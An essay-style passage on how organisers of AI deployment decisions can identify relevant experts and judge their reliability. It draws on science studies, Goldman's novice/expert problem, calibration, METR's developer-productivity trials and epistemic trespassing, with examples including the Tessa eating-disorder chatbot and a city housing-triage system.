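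AIDS activists won several changes. Researchers loosened entry criteria and let participants take drugs to prevent infections. Under a scheme called parallel track, patients who couldn't join a trial could get some experimental drugs. Regulators became more willing to approve a drug provisionally based on a blood measure, such as the number of CD4 immune cells, before anyone knew whether the drug prolonged life. Activists also gained seats on the committees that planned federally funded trials.

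The activists disagreed among themselves about how closely to work with officials. Those who had mastered the science spent more and more time with researchers, and others in the movement wondered whom they now spoke for. In 1992 a number of New York's treatment specialists left ACT UP and founded the Treatment Action Group. In 1994 the new group urged regulators not to approve the drug saquinavir early without a larger trial, while other activists wanted patients to have it as soon as possible. Both sides understood the data but disagreed about inductive risk, in this case how much evidence dying people should have to wait for. An organiser who had invited one well-informed activist to speak for patients would have heard only one side of this disagreement.

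*AIDS and Objectivity*, a review of Epstein's later book in Issues in Science and Technology, summarises the book's argument that no single trial can settle whether a drug works. How far people accept a trial depends partly on whether they trust those who interpret it. If so, a sceptic could say that "expert" just means someone who has won that kind of trust. This definition would be little help in choosing advisers, who have to be picked before anyone knows whose claims will prevail.

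### Experts with and without certificates

Collins and Evans wrote their 2002 paper on the "third wave" of science studies partly to escape this problem. They begin with the *problem of legitimacy*, which is that decisions made only by qualified experts can lose public support and leave out what other people know. Including more people helps, but leads to the *problem of extension*, which is how far to widen participation. If sheep farmers belong in the discussion, it isn't obvious why anyone else should be excluded.

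The three waves are a deliberately crude history of how social scientists have thought about this:

- In the 1950s and 1960s, most took the authority of scientists for granted, even on subjects outside their own field.
- From the early 1970s, sociologists (Collins among them) showed that experiments and evidence alone don't end scientific disputes, and that social factors help to close them. This explained a lot about science, but it made it hard to say why a scientist's advice should count for more than anyone else's.
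- Collins and Evans propose a third wave that accepts those findings but treats expertise as something real, which people acquire through experience. Politicians can't wait for scientists to agree, so they need some way to recognise experts before the dispute is over.

Collins and Evans call the Cumbrian farmers *experience-based experts*, meaning experts who lack a certificate. They consider the phrase "lay expert" a contradiction. The farmers were a small group with unusual knowledge, so including them gives no reason to include the whole population.

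Collins and Evans separate what the farmers knew from what they were owed by imagining that London financiers had bought the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers. Most of the stake in the outcome would have passed to the financiers, but the farmers would have kept their knowledge. The financiers would deserve a say because they owned the sheep, but the farmers would still deserve a hearing on how sheep behave when fenced in.

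Collins and Evans distinguish three levels of expertise, based on their own experience of studying scientists:

- *No expertise* is where the sociologist starts. It isn't enough to hold a useful conversation with practitioners.
- *Interactional expertise* is enough command of a field's language to discuss it well with practitioners, without being able to do the work.
- *Contributory expertise* is enough skill to do the work and add to it.

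Interactional expertise is harder to get than it sounds because it requires spending time with practitioners. *Discriminating Citizens*, by Evans and Plows, uses a later version of the scheme that separates it from what someone can learn by reading, even from research papers. A manager who has read fifty papers on sepsis may still not know which ones doctors no longer believe.

People can have contributory expertise in their own field without interactional expertise in the other side's. The farmers knew how to keep hill sheep alive but couldn't explain this in terms the ministry recognised. Collins and Evans argue that two groups can combine their knowledge if only one learns to understand the other. The ministry's scientists were better placed to do this, so they should have learned from the farmers. If neither group can do this, someone who understands both should represent the group that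 isn't being heard.

The resulting boundary separates specialists, with or without certificates, from everyone else, so a scientist outside their specialism counts as an ordinary citizen. Collins and Evans argue that, besides lacking specialist knowledge, such scientists tend to be more certain of a result than the people who did the work, because they hear a simplified version while specialists hear all the objections. By this standard, a language-model researcher has no special standing on whether a discharge letter is safe, and a cardiologist has none on why the model made up a dose.

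Collins and Evans make a partial exception for what they call *referred expertise*. Someone who has done serious technical work in one field may be good at managing a project in another, because they know what it takes to contribute to a field. A former engineer might therefore run a hospital's AI project well without being an authority on sepsis or the model.

The boundary of relevant expertise can also exclude people. In 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a flask of the kind used to carry spent nuclear fuel, and television viewers saw the flask survive. Other experts pointed out that the organisers had removed the wheels from the flask's wagon and the rails beyond the point of impact, and that leaving either in place might have made the crash worse. Viewers couldn't have known that this mattered. A hospital board watching a polished demonstration of a medical chatbot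 has the same difficulty, because it can see that the answers are fluent but not which questions the supplier left out.

### The objections

Two scholars of science and society replied in the same journal in 2003. Jasanoff (2003), in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, objected that public participation does more than supply knowledge that experts lack. It also lets people hold experts to account and challenge how they have framed a problem. Evans and Plows cite Jasanoff's example of American federal agencies, which by law must publish proposed rules and invite comments, without requiring commenters to prove their expertise.

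*Seasick on the Third Wave?* (Wynne, 2003) makes the familiar argument that experts shouldn't decide on their own what a dispute is about. Some critics took this to mean that the public knows better than scientists. Wynne denied this in 2008, claiming instead that the public knows "better than you think they do" and that every citizen is qualified to help decide what the issue is. Wynne accused Collins and Evans of treating nuclear power as purely a question of safety, as if parliament had already settled everything else about it.

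Collins and Evans answered their critics in *King Canute meets the Beach Boys* (2003), and they and their colleagues have continued to separate the technical phase of a decision from the political phase. People contribute to the technical phase because of what they know, and to the political phase because they are citizens or have something at stake. Evans and Plows add that the two phases probably need separate meetings with different people.

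The two sides are partly answering different questions. Collins and Evans offer a way to decide whom to believe about sheep, while Jasanoff and Wynne are concerned with who may argue that the discussion should cover more than sheep. Someone organising a deployment decision needs a list of people for each question, and the lists will overlap. It would be a mistake to use the list of experts to decide who may object to the project.

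Collins and colleagues have argued their side most forcefully over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. In the 1990s some parents saw signs of autism in their child soon after the injection and blamed it. Epidemiologists found no detectable rise in autism in countries that had adopted the vaccine. Children get the vaccine at about the age when autism often becomes noticeable, so some parents would see one follow the other even if there were no connection. Collins and colleagues say that Jasanoff and Wynne ended up supporting the parents. But Collins and colleagues' own notes of a 2008 workshop record Wynne making a weaker claim, that the parents were asking "relevant questions" that officials had unreasonably dismissed.

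Even so, the example shows a limit of first-hand experience. The parents were experts on their own children, but they couldn't know from that what would have happened without the vaccine. The farmers had better grounds for their warning about fences, because they had seen how confinement affected many sheep over many years. When someone's expertise rests on experience, it is useful to ask whether that experience would have shown them if they were wrong.

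### Which fields count?

Before choosing experts, someone has to decide which fields are relevant. Collins and Evans admit they have "almost nothing to say" about this. They suggest asking whether a field's skills are continuous with those of the scientists already working on the problem. By this test, sheep farming but not astrology is continuous with the ecology of radioactive pasture. Beyond that, they appeal to the shared outlook of Western science, and accept that it may change.

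This works for astrology, but AI raises harder cases. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to talk with dying patients at night. Palliative-care doctors obviously have relevant expertise. A chaplain may have sat with more dying people than any of them, but Collins and Evans class theology with astrology as discontinuous with the relevant science. They could reply that the chaplain's experience of bedside conversation is relevant and the theology isn't. That seems right for some patients but wrong for a devout one who wants to talk about divine judgment.

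The person running the process has to choose which fields to include, and that is partly a choice about what the chatbot is for. It is safer to include a doubtful field at the start, when doing so takes only an afternoon's conversation, and weigh its advice later. Jasanoff's *Technologies of Humility* offers a useful alternative that doesn't start from fields. It proposes that policymakers examine framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning. For these, an organiser might ask how we have posed the problem, who could get hurt, who gains and who loses, and how we would find out that we were wrong. Asking who could get hurt at 3 a.m. leads fairly quickly to night nurses and families, whatever their field.

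### A chatbot for people with eating disorders

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, was closing its telephone helpline but still offered a chatbot called Tessa. That May, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, tried it. NPR reported in June that Tessa suggested she lose one or two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day, and recommended that she weigh herself weekly. Maxwell published the exchange, and the charity took the chatbot down.

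Psychologists had designed Tessa and tested a version of it in a randomised trial, with encouraging results. But that version could give only prewritten answers. The company that ran the software had since added a generative AI feature, and the charity said nobody had told it about the change.

Tessa's advice would look harmless to many testers, since plenty of doctors would tell an overweight patient much the same thing. Someone checking the answers for insults, invented facts or illegal content would probably have passed them. Maxwell recognised them as dangerous because similar advice had been part of the illness.

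The case is weaker evidence for the special insight of patients than it first appears. Any eating-disorder clinician would also have spotted the problem, and a psychologist who tried Tessa soon afterwards got similar answers. The clinicians who knew Tessa best had approved a different product, and Maxwell's advantage was having a reason to look at the new one. One person's report was enough here, unlike in the vaccine dispute, because the charity only needed to know that Tessa *could* say such things to people with eating disorders. To learn how often it did, the charity would have had to run the tests that technical experts run.

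### How to search

Suppose a city wants software to decide which applicants for emergency housing see a caseworker first. The supplier's engineers and the head of the housing department are already involved. The best way to find everyone else with relevant knowledge is to start with the assumptions behind the supplier's claims.

The Cumbrian forecast depended on the soil. If an official had asked which soils the research came from, and then who had studied caesium in peat, they would have found the ecologists before the farmers sold any lambs. The housing software might assume that applicants describe their situation accurately on the form. The city should ask who would know if they didn't, such as caseworkers and the receptionist who watches people fill it in. For example, a woman leaving a violent partner may write only "family dispute" because the partner reads her post.

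Next, the city should ask who has done this work, and how recently. The head of the department may have been a good caseworker fifteen years ago, before the current form existed. Someone with contributory expertise can usually describe a difficult case from last week in detail. People without the job title, such as volunteers at an advice charity who help with applications, also do much of the work.

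People who have lived under a similar system also have relevant knowledge. Another city may have ranked applicants by a points score for years, and both its staff and its applicants will know things that no test of the new software would reveal, such as which answers people learn to exaggerate. People who gave up on applying are harder to find, because satisfaction surveys don't include them. Advice charities and schools may know some of them.

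| Who | What they can tell the city | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Current caseworkers | What applicants tend to leave off the form | How the software handles rare cases |
| People who applied and gave up | Where the process loses people | How many others it loses |
| Staff in a city with a points score | What changed after a year of use | Whether this product has the same faults |
| The supplier's engineers | Which inputs move an applicant up the list | Whether those inputs mean what the form implies |

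An open invitation is a poor substitute for searching for people with relevant knowledge. In 2003 the British government held a national debate on genetically modified crops, with about 670 public meetings, attended mostly by people who already cared about the subject. The organisers also recruited 77 people to match the wider population, and their views differed from those of the people at the meetings. Evans and Plows point out that self-selected audiences are a problem for hearing from ordinary citizens, but much less of a problem for finding people with something to contribute. A meeting about housing software might therefore turn up a useful campaigner, but it won't show what the public thinks. Something like a citizens' panel would be better for that.

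The city also needs someone who can translate between the groups. A data analyst who used to be a caseworker could turn "people write 'family dispute' when they're frightened" into a test the engineers can run. Translators can also miss things. In Flint, Michigan, Marc Edwards, a specialist in lead in water, took up residents' complaints and concluded that the contaminated river water had leached lead from the pipes. Flint went back to its old water supply. Critics of Collins and colleagues argue that this focus on lead kept Edwards from recognizing other problems, including Legionnaires' disease. Collins and colleagues answer that a better translator would have dealt with all the complaints. That is a lot to ask of one person, so it makes sense to let residents or applicants check the translation and to keep a list of the complaints nobody has translated yet.

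To find more names, the city can ask each person to name someone who would disagree with them and anyone else who has seen this go wrong. It can stop when several new people in a row raise nothing new. People tend to recommend their friends, though, so a few names should come from elsewhere, such as complaint files or appeals from people the city turned away.

The people identified as having relevant knowledge should try the software itself on cases they know, since a description leaves out whatever its author didn't think to mention. They should try it again when it changes. The housing contract could require the supplier to announce any new feature and give the same caseworkers and former applicants a week to test it before it goes live. Tessa's designers and Sharon Maxwell could each have caught the dieting advice in an afternoon if somebody had offered them the new version.

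## Checking an adviser's record before deferring

Some of the people on the city's list will contradict each other. Suppose the supplier's data scientist expects the housing software to push an urgent applicant down the queue about once a month, while a researcher who studied a rival product expects this every day. The housing director can't check either estimate and has to decide by the end of the quarter.

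Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/expert problem. Assuming the director stays a novice, for lack of time or training, the problem is whether the director can still have good reasons to trust one expert over the other. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track record. Each is harder to use when the subject is a new AI system.

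### Arguments and allies

Listening to the two experts argue gives the director only limited help. The director can't tell whether the data scientist's premises are true or whether they support the conclusion, because judging either takes expertise the director lacks. But if the researcher answers every objection and the data scientist leaves several unanswered, that is some evidence that the researcher knows more. Goldman warns against reading much into speed and polish, since a well-coached witness has both. The warning matters more now that a chatbot can draft a fluent answer to any objection in seconds. A live discussion, with caseworkers asking follow-up questions, is harder to fake than an exchange of memos.

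The director could instead count how many other experts take each side, but whether this works depends on how those experts reached their opinions. Suppose an adviser calls a system safe 80 per cent of the time when it is safe and 20 per cent of the time when it isn't. If the director starts with even odds, hearing "safe" raises the odds that the system is safe to four to one, a probability of 80 per cent. If a second, equally reliable adviser checks the system separately and also calls it safe, the odds multiply by four again, to sixteen to one, or about 94 per cent.

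If the second adviser just repeats the first, the odds stay at four to one. Goldman shows that someone who agrees with the first adviser only 40 per cent of the time also adds nothing, if they are as likely to agree when the first adviser is wrong as when the first adviser is right. Agreement counts only to the extent that the second adviser might have caught the first one's mistake.

There may be only one body of evidence about a new AI product. Ten specialists who have read only the developer's test report provide little more guidance than one, so asking each of them how they reached their view is more useful than taking a vote.

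Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since a degree means that the people who award it think the holder has learned what they teach. Credentials are useful where there is an established field to learn, but no licence covers how a particular chatbot behaves with patients renewing their prescriptions.

A novice can often learn about an adviser's interests more easily. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have picked better drugs to study, but a gap that wide is a reason for caution. With a new AI system, though, insiders and outside critics may both have something to gain. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a novice should think when every available expert may be biased.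 Comparing interests won't settle whom to trust in that case, but it still helps to notice when someone speaks against their own interests. If the supplier's data scientist volunteers that the software does badly with handwritten forms, the director can probably believe it.

### What a track record can prove

Goldman thinks the fifth kind of evidence, track record, may be the best. Novices can often check a record without knowing the right answers in advance, because many answers that only experts can work out beforehand are obvious to everyone later. In 2001 few people could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether one happens. Similarly, someone who can't repair an engine can see whether a mechanic's cars run afterwards. Luck is an unlikely explanation for a right answer when there were thousands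 of possible wrong ones. An expert whose record checks out can also vouch for others, including the people they trained.

A new AI system has no outcomes to check, and an adviser's past successes may concern a model that the developer has since replaced. Even established experts' records can be hard to check. Goldman notes that jurors can't leave the courtroom to research a witness's past, and he reaches a mixed conclusion about whether novices can judge experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic, concluding that such methods won't reliably take a novice from doubt to a better-justified judgment.

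That may be right about jurors and people reading two rival newspaper columns. An organiser of a deployment decision is better off because they have weeks or months, a budget, and the power to make advisers commit to their views before the results come in.

### When experience teaches

Many advisers have no written record and offer years of experience instead. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Kahneman and Klein tried to work out when that is enough. They started from opposite views of expert intuition. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. He kept feeling sure even after the training school's results showed that the assessments were close to worthless. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of one course of action, imagined carrying it out, and got it right.

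Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. They concluded that experience produces reliable intuition under two conditions. The situation must contain regular clues to what will happen next, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect dangerous infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Sick babies do show early signs, and nurses soon find out which babies were ill. Stock prices offer no such clues, because they already reflect any public information that could predict them.

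People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and infected patients by not washing hands in between. AI can create a similar loop. If the housing software marks some applicants as low priority and caseworkers then never visit them, nobody records an emergency and the software looks accurate.

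The philosopher Moti Mizrahi goes further in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, concluding that under uncertainty experts' judgments are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgments, or than chance. But this treats the nurses and the stock-pickers alike. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in judgment exists but emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

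Those conditions can hold for one part of a person's job and fail for another. Auditors may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters do better with temperature than with hail. So it makes sense to ask about the particular judgment the adviser is offering:

| Judgment | Who gets feedback | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| This patient is getting worse | The ward nurse | Hours |
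| The model will fail on this kind of prompt | The person testing it | Minutes, but the lesson may expire with the next version |
| Patients will tell a chatbot less about side effects than they tell a doctor | Hardly anyone | Months, if someone compares |
| AI will do most of this job by 2030 | Nobody yet | Years |

An adviser's confidence is a poor guide in all four rows. Kahneman and Klein argue that a wrong hunch feels the same as a right one, and that people feel surest when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy. Willingness to decline a question is a better sign. People who get clear feedback and face consequences for their errors, such as structural engineers, tend to know the limits of their competence and who else to ask.

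### Counting how often they are right

Comparing advisers' confidence with results is a sounder way to judge it. Advisers, like software, can be well or badly calibrated. If an adviser is well calibrated, things they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. In this invented example, three advisers each estimated the chance that each of 20 past software pilots would meet its targets. Ten pilots did.

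| Adviser | Ten pilots they favoured | Ten pilots they doubted | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Said 90%; 7 succeeded | Said 10%; 3 succeeded | 0.25 |
| Ben | Said 70%; 7 succeeded | Said 30%; 3 succeeded | 0.21 |
| Cal | Said 50% for all 20; 10 succeeded | (the same 20) | 0.25 |

The last column is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), averaged over all the pilots. Lower is better. When Ana said 90 per cent, the squared error was 0.1² = 0.01 if the pilot succeeded and 0.9² = 0.81 if it failed. Cal is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between pilots, because Cal gives every one the same 50 per cent.

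Ana and Ben know the same amount and sorted the pilots equally well, but Ana's overconfidence lowers her score so much that she does no better than Cal. This matters when somebody acts on the forecasts. A hospital that launches a pilot only if the chance of success is at least 80 per cent would launch ten on Ana's advice, three of which would fail, and none on Ben's. Ana would probably be the most persuasive of the three if the hospital had no record to check, but with the record it can read her "90 per cent" as 70 and learn as much from her as from Ben.

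Twenty predictions are enough to show that Ana is overconfident. If the pilots were unrelated, someone who was really right 90 per cent of the time would get 14 or fewer out of 20 only about once in 90 tries. Milder overconfidence is harder to detect, because the same person would get 16 or fewer right about 13 per cent of the time by chance.

### Forecasting whether AI would help programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most direct tests of experts' forecasts about AI. The researchers, who work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wanted to know how much AI tools speed up skilled programmers. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer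 could use AI on each task. The developers used tools available from February to June 2025, mostly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models.

Before the results were in, the researchers asked for predictions. The developers made theirs task by task, and afterwards estimated how much AI had helped. Machine-learning and economics experts read a detailed description of the study and could earn $50 or $100 for an accurate guess. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the average answers come to:

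| Source | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | 61 |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 62 |
| The developers, beforehand | 76 |
| The developers, afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

Both the developers and the outside experts expected AI to save time, but the work took longer with it. The estimated increase is uncertain, from 2 to 39 per cent, but the whole range is a slowdown. The developers were less wrong than the outside experts, but even after months of doing the work, they still believed AI had saved them time.

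The experts' agreement illustrates Goldman's point about numbers. Two professions gave answers that differed by one minute, and both were far off. Earlier trials, which used set exercises, had found speed-ups of 21 and 56 per cent, so forecasters who relied on that research would have made the same mistake.

The developers also show that expertise can be patchy. They estimated how long individual tasks would take fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, and they had years of feedback on such estimates. But nobody who finishes a task with AI finds out how long the same task would have taken without AI. Similarly, the parents who blamed a vaccine for their child's autism couldn't observe whether the child would have developed autism without the vaccine.

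Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from experts working on large, mature projects they know very well, and said later models could well change the result. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant admitted withholding tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The participant also thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

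METR's follow-up largely supports this. In a new experiment from August 2025, METR (2026) tracked 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones over more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI (range: 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new ones took 4 per cent less (range: 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and between 30 and 50 per cent held back some tasks for that reason. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

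The forecasters were wrong about the spring of 2025, but a sceptic who cited that trial in 2026 as evidence that AI slows programmers down would probably have been wrong too. METR believes developers were likely faster with AI by then, though it calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster. An adviser's record on AI goes out of date faster than a mechanic's, so a hospital checking that record should ask which models the predictions were about.

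Knowing about a past error seems to make people more careful. METR (2026) published a survey in May about how much AI had raised the value of people's work, and its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects they had in mind the earlier gap between belief and measurement. Lower estimates aren't necessarily more accurate.

### A company and a country disagree

Advisers' expectations for the future are harder to check. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the views of staff at the AI developer Anthropic with those of American adults. Of the staff who responded, 91 per cent expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39 per cent of the public. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their own current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers.

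The survey doesn't show whether Anthropic's staff disagree with the public because they know more or because they have something to sell. They see research that the public doesn't, which is an advantage. But they have a stake in the company, and people who expect rapid progress are more likely to work there. They also learn from one another, so agreement among 91 per cent of them is much weaker evidence than the same level of agreement among strangers who had each looked into the question separately. The public's answers aren't 10,000 independent judgments either, since most people get their impressions from a few products and news stories.

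The 91 per cent figure is the share of people who said yes, but it is also easy to misread as a probability. If each of those people thought the chance was 60 per cent, the survey result would be the same, and a failure in 2030 would count much less against their judgement.

A Korean-language summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff saw today's AI in much the same way. Both groups also linked AI doing more of their own work to higher unemployment, to a similar degree. They disagreed about how fast AI will improve. That disagreement matters a great deal to a government planning for the 2030s, but much less to the housing director, who wants to know what one product will do to next month's applicants.

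The two groups also differ in how much time they say AI saves them. Among people who use AI at work, 59 per cent of Anthropic's staff and 26 per cent of American adults said it cut the time for some tasks to a quarter or less. METR's 2025 trial gives reason to doubt such reports, because the developers in it were mistakenly sure that they had saved time. Dated predictions that each group made several years ago would be better evidence of who forecasts AI well.

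### Making a record when there isn't one

The director can copy METR's method on a small scale. The city has last year's applications and knows which turned out to be urgent. Before anyone runs the software on them, the data scientist and the researcher each write down, separately, how many urgent cases they expect it to put in the bottom half of the queue, with a range they are 90 per cent sure of. Then the city runs the software. The test takes a few days and lets the director answer, by counting, a question that otherwise only experts could answer. The result alone might settle the dispute.

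Old applications can't show how people will behave once the software is live, so the city would also need advisers to predict what will happen in the first weeks of a small pilot, such as how often caseworkers will overrule the ranking and how many applicants will phone to ask why they are waiting. Asking each adviser for ten or twenty such predictions gives a rough idea of who is well calibrated. The advisers need to answer separately, because their estimates will converge if they see each other's numbers.

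An adviser who accurately predicted a deployment's first six weeks isn't necessarily reliable about the next five years. Kahneman and Klein think professionals can become overconfident this way, because they get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments and little on their long-term ones. Judging advisers by their record also favors people who are good at predicting numbers. A former applicant who gives very poor estimates of call volumes may still be the only person who knows why people stop calling.

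### How far to defer

Even if the researcher's record proves much stronger, the director still has to decide how much weight to give the researcher's opinion when the two disagree.

One answer is that people should drop their own view entirely. Lange traces this position, *preemptionism*, to the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. On this view, an authority's judgment replaces a person's own reasons instead of being weighed with them. The main argument is that if someone has a better track record than you, then each time you overrule them based on your own opinion, you are more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. The same would apply to a doctor overruling a more accurate diagnostic program.

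The rival *total evidence* view, which Jennifer Lackey and others defend, treats the authority's judgment as a strong reason that a person should weigh with everything else they know. Suppose the researcher is right 90 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions and the director 70 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 34 questions in 100, and the researcher will be right on 27 of those. So someone who weighs everything should still side with the researcher when the two disagree.

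The two views differ over how confident the director should then be. A preemptionist director would stay 90 per cent confident in the researcher's answer, while one who weighs both opinions would drop to 27 in 34, or about 79 per cent. If the city requires 85 per cent confidence before it goes live, the first would launch and the second would ask for more testing. The gap closes as the director's accuracy falls to 50 per cent, where disagreement carries no information and both views give 90 per cent. A preemptionist could add that most people think they are right 70 per cent of the time when the figure is nearer 50, a fair worry after METR's trial.

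Preemptionism works badly when the adviser has missed something. An official who knew that the research on caesium came from clay soils would have had a reason to doubt the three-week forecast, even if the scientists knew much more about radiation in general. Preemptionism would have had the official replace that reason with their verdict. Lackey also objects that people who have learned to trust a bad authority would have no way left to notice that it is bad.

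Lange, who favours total evidence, proposes deferring by default but reconsidering when the question lies outside what the authority has shown it can do, when there are signs of bias or repeated errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when you have evidence that the authority probably didn't consider. Lange wrote these rules for deferring to AI systems, but they work just as well for human advisers. The charity behind Tessa could have applied the first rule, because the psychologists' good record covered only prewritten answers.

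The fourth situation is the one most open to abuse, because almost anyone can persuade themselves that the experts overlooked something. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley argue that outsiders almost always lack the practical sense of whom to defer to and how, which comes from long experience in a field. They take deference to mean treating experts' opinions very seriously and dissenting cautiously, which leaves room to disagree. The director could therefore take the supposed oversight to the researcher before acting on it. If the researcher has a good answer, the director has learned something. If the answer is vague, or the researcher hadn't thought of the problem, the city can test that point before the software goes live.

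## Spotting technical experts who judge beyond their field

A good record in one area can also lead people to trust an expert too readily in another. Suppose the city's test shows that the researcher predicts the housing software's mistakes well. The researcher then remarks that the city could manage with half its caseworkers. The record covers only the software, but the remark comes from the same trusted person in the same meeting, so the director, and even the researcher, may not notice the change of subject.

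In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) uses the title phrase for experts who pass judgment in a field where they lack the competence they have elsewhere. For Ballantyne, an expert needs enough evidence to answer a field's questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Trespassers lack one or both but hold confident opinions anyway. Ballantyne doesn't object to experts exploring another field's questions, as long as they aren't sure of the answers.

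A clear example is Linus Pauling, who won one Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for campaigning against nuclear weapons. He later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat diseases such as cancer and cure the common cold. When medical researchers tested these claims and found no such effects, he accused them of fraud and careless science. Vitamin manufacturers paid for his vitamin C campaign and made fortunes.

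Other cases are more debatable. Reviewers complained that the philosopher Colin McGinn had written a book about disgust without knowing the research on it, and McGinn replied that the book's main question belonged to philosophy. Ballantyne also mentions the biologist Richard Dawkins, whose writing on religion annoys philosophers of religion. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* argues that those philosophers don't own the subject, since clergy and sociologists study religion too. People can accuse outsiders of trespassing to protect their own field, so the accuser should be able to say what the outsider has missed.

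### Questions that need two fields

Ballantyne calls a question *hybridized* if answering it properly takes evidence or skills from more than one field. Finding out what killed the dinosaurs takes palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers. Most questions about deploying AI are hybridized too. Whether the city needs fewer caseworkers depends on how well the software ranks applications and on how much of their day caseworkers spend ranking them.

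Experts who realise they have answered a question that extends beyond their field without help from other experts have reason to be less sure of the answer. They could learn the other field, as the philosopher Al Mele did after some scientists announced that free will was an illusion, but few people have the time. They could also choose a narrower question within their own field, but this often works less well than it seems, since even an error rate depends on caseworkers deciding which rankings were wrong.

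A third option is to answer conditionally. An engineer can't say whether applicants will come to harm, but might be able to say, "If caseworkers had visited only the top 100 applicants last year, six urgent cases would have gone without a visit." Caseworkers can then say whether they would visit only the top 100.

### Excuses for trespassing

Ballantyne considers three defences that trespassers might offer. All three can be sound, but trespassers seldom have good reason to think that theirs is.

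Technical experts can fairly ignore another field if it has nothing useful to add, as with astrology. But an outsider usually can't tell whether a field is worthless without learning a good deal about it or asking someone who has. For example, an engineer who thinks caseworkers just go by gut feeling may not know what the caseworkers are looking for.

Experts who judge beyond their field may also defend doing so by claiming that their own evidence settles the matter. If it does, they should be able to explain why well-informed people still disagree.

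Ballantyne expects experts who judge beyond their field to defend themselves most often by saying that their skills carry over. Sometimes skills do. In an experiment from 1908, repeated in 1941, schoolboys shot at an underwater target. Those who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to adjust when the experimenters changed the depth. But a skill can fail after even a small change of setting. In a Brazilian study, children who could do sums while selling corn and peanuts in the street couldn't solve similar problems on paper at school.

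People also use skills where they don't apply. Researchers told schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. About three-quarters gave a number. One boy answered 36 and said the question was easy because "I only had to add".

Lawsky, a law professor, describes a philosopher who wrote a blog post explaining a short, plainly worded section of the American tax code. Philosophers are trained to read difficult texts, but this one got the section completely wrong, then got it wrong again when correcting the post.

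People who evaluate AI face a similar temptation, because they can nearly always calculate a score. An engineer can measure how closely the housing software matches last year's decisions, even if last year's staff gave priority to whoever phoned most often. The engineer could calculate that score correctly and still learn little about who most needed a home.

Even a skill that carries over to another field isn't enough, because the outsider still lacks that field's evidence. Ballantyne compares experts who judge outside their field with a classical pianist who claims to play jazz like Oscar Peterson without having studied it. Listeners would want to hear the pianist play jazz before believing the claim. Similarly, an adviser who claims that a skill carries over should be able to point to judgments in the new field that turned out well.

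### Neighbours

Philosophers who find this too strict reply that fields overlap, and that a lot of useful work depends on people crossing between them. Suppose a cancer specialist recommends a bone marrow transplant, but the blood specialist in charge of the patient decides against it because the patient can't absorb enough nutrition. The blood specialist has reasonably overruled an expert on cancer treatment, because the blood specialist knows a fair amount about that field and more about the rest of the patient's condition.

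On this view, people may speak about a neighbouring field only as far as they are competent in it. A hospital lawyer who helps write the policy on brain death can explain how the policy defines it, but shouldn't choose a patient's sedative. An engineer who has spent three years building software alongside caseworkers may well be right that an application form confuses people, but may not know which families can safely wait another week.

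Levy and Varley accept part of this reply. They think outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise, but that this isn't enough to justify trespassing, because outsiders must also know when and to whom to defer. An engineer might have read all the official guidance on housing need but not know that caseworkers treat one of its categories as a formality, or which colleague to ask about it.

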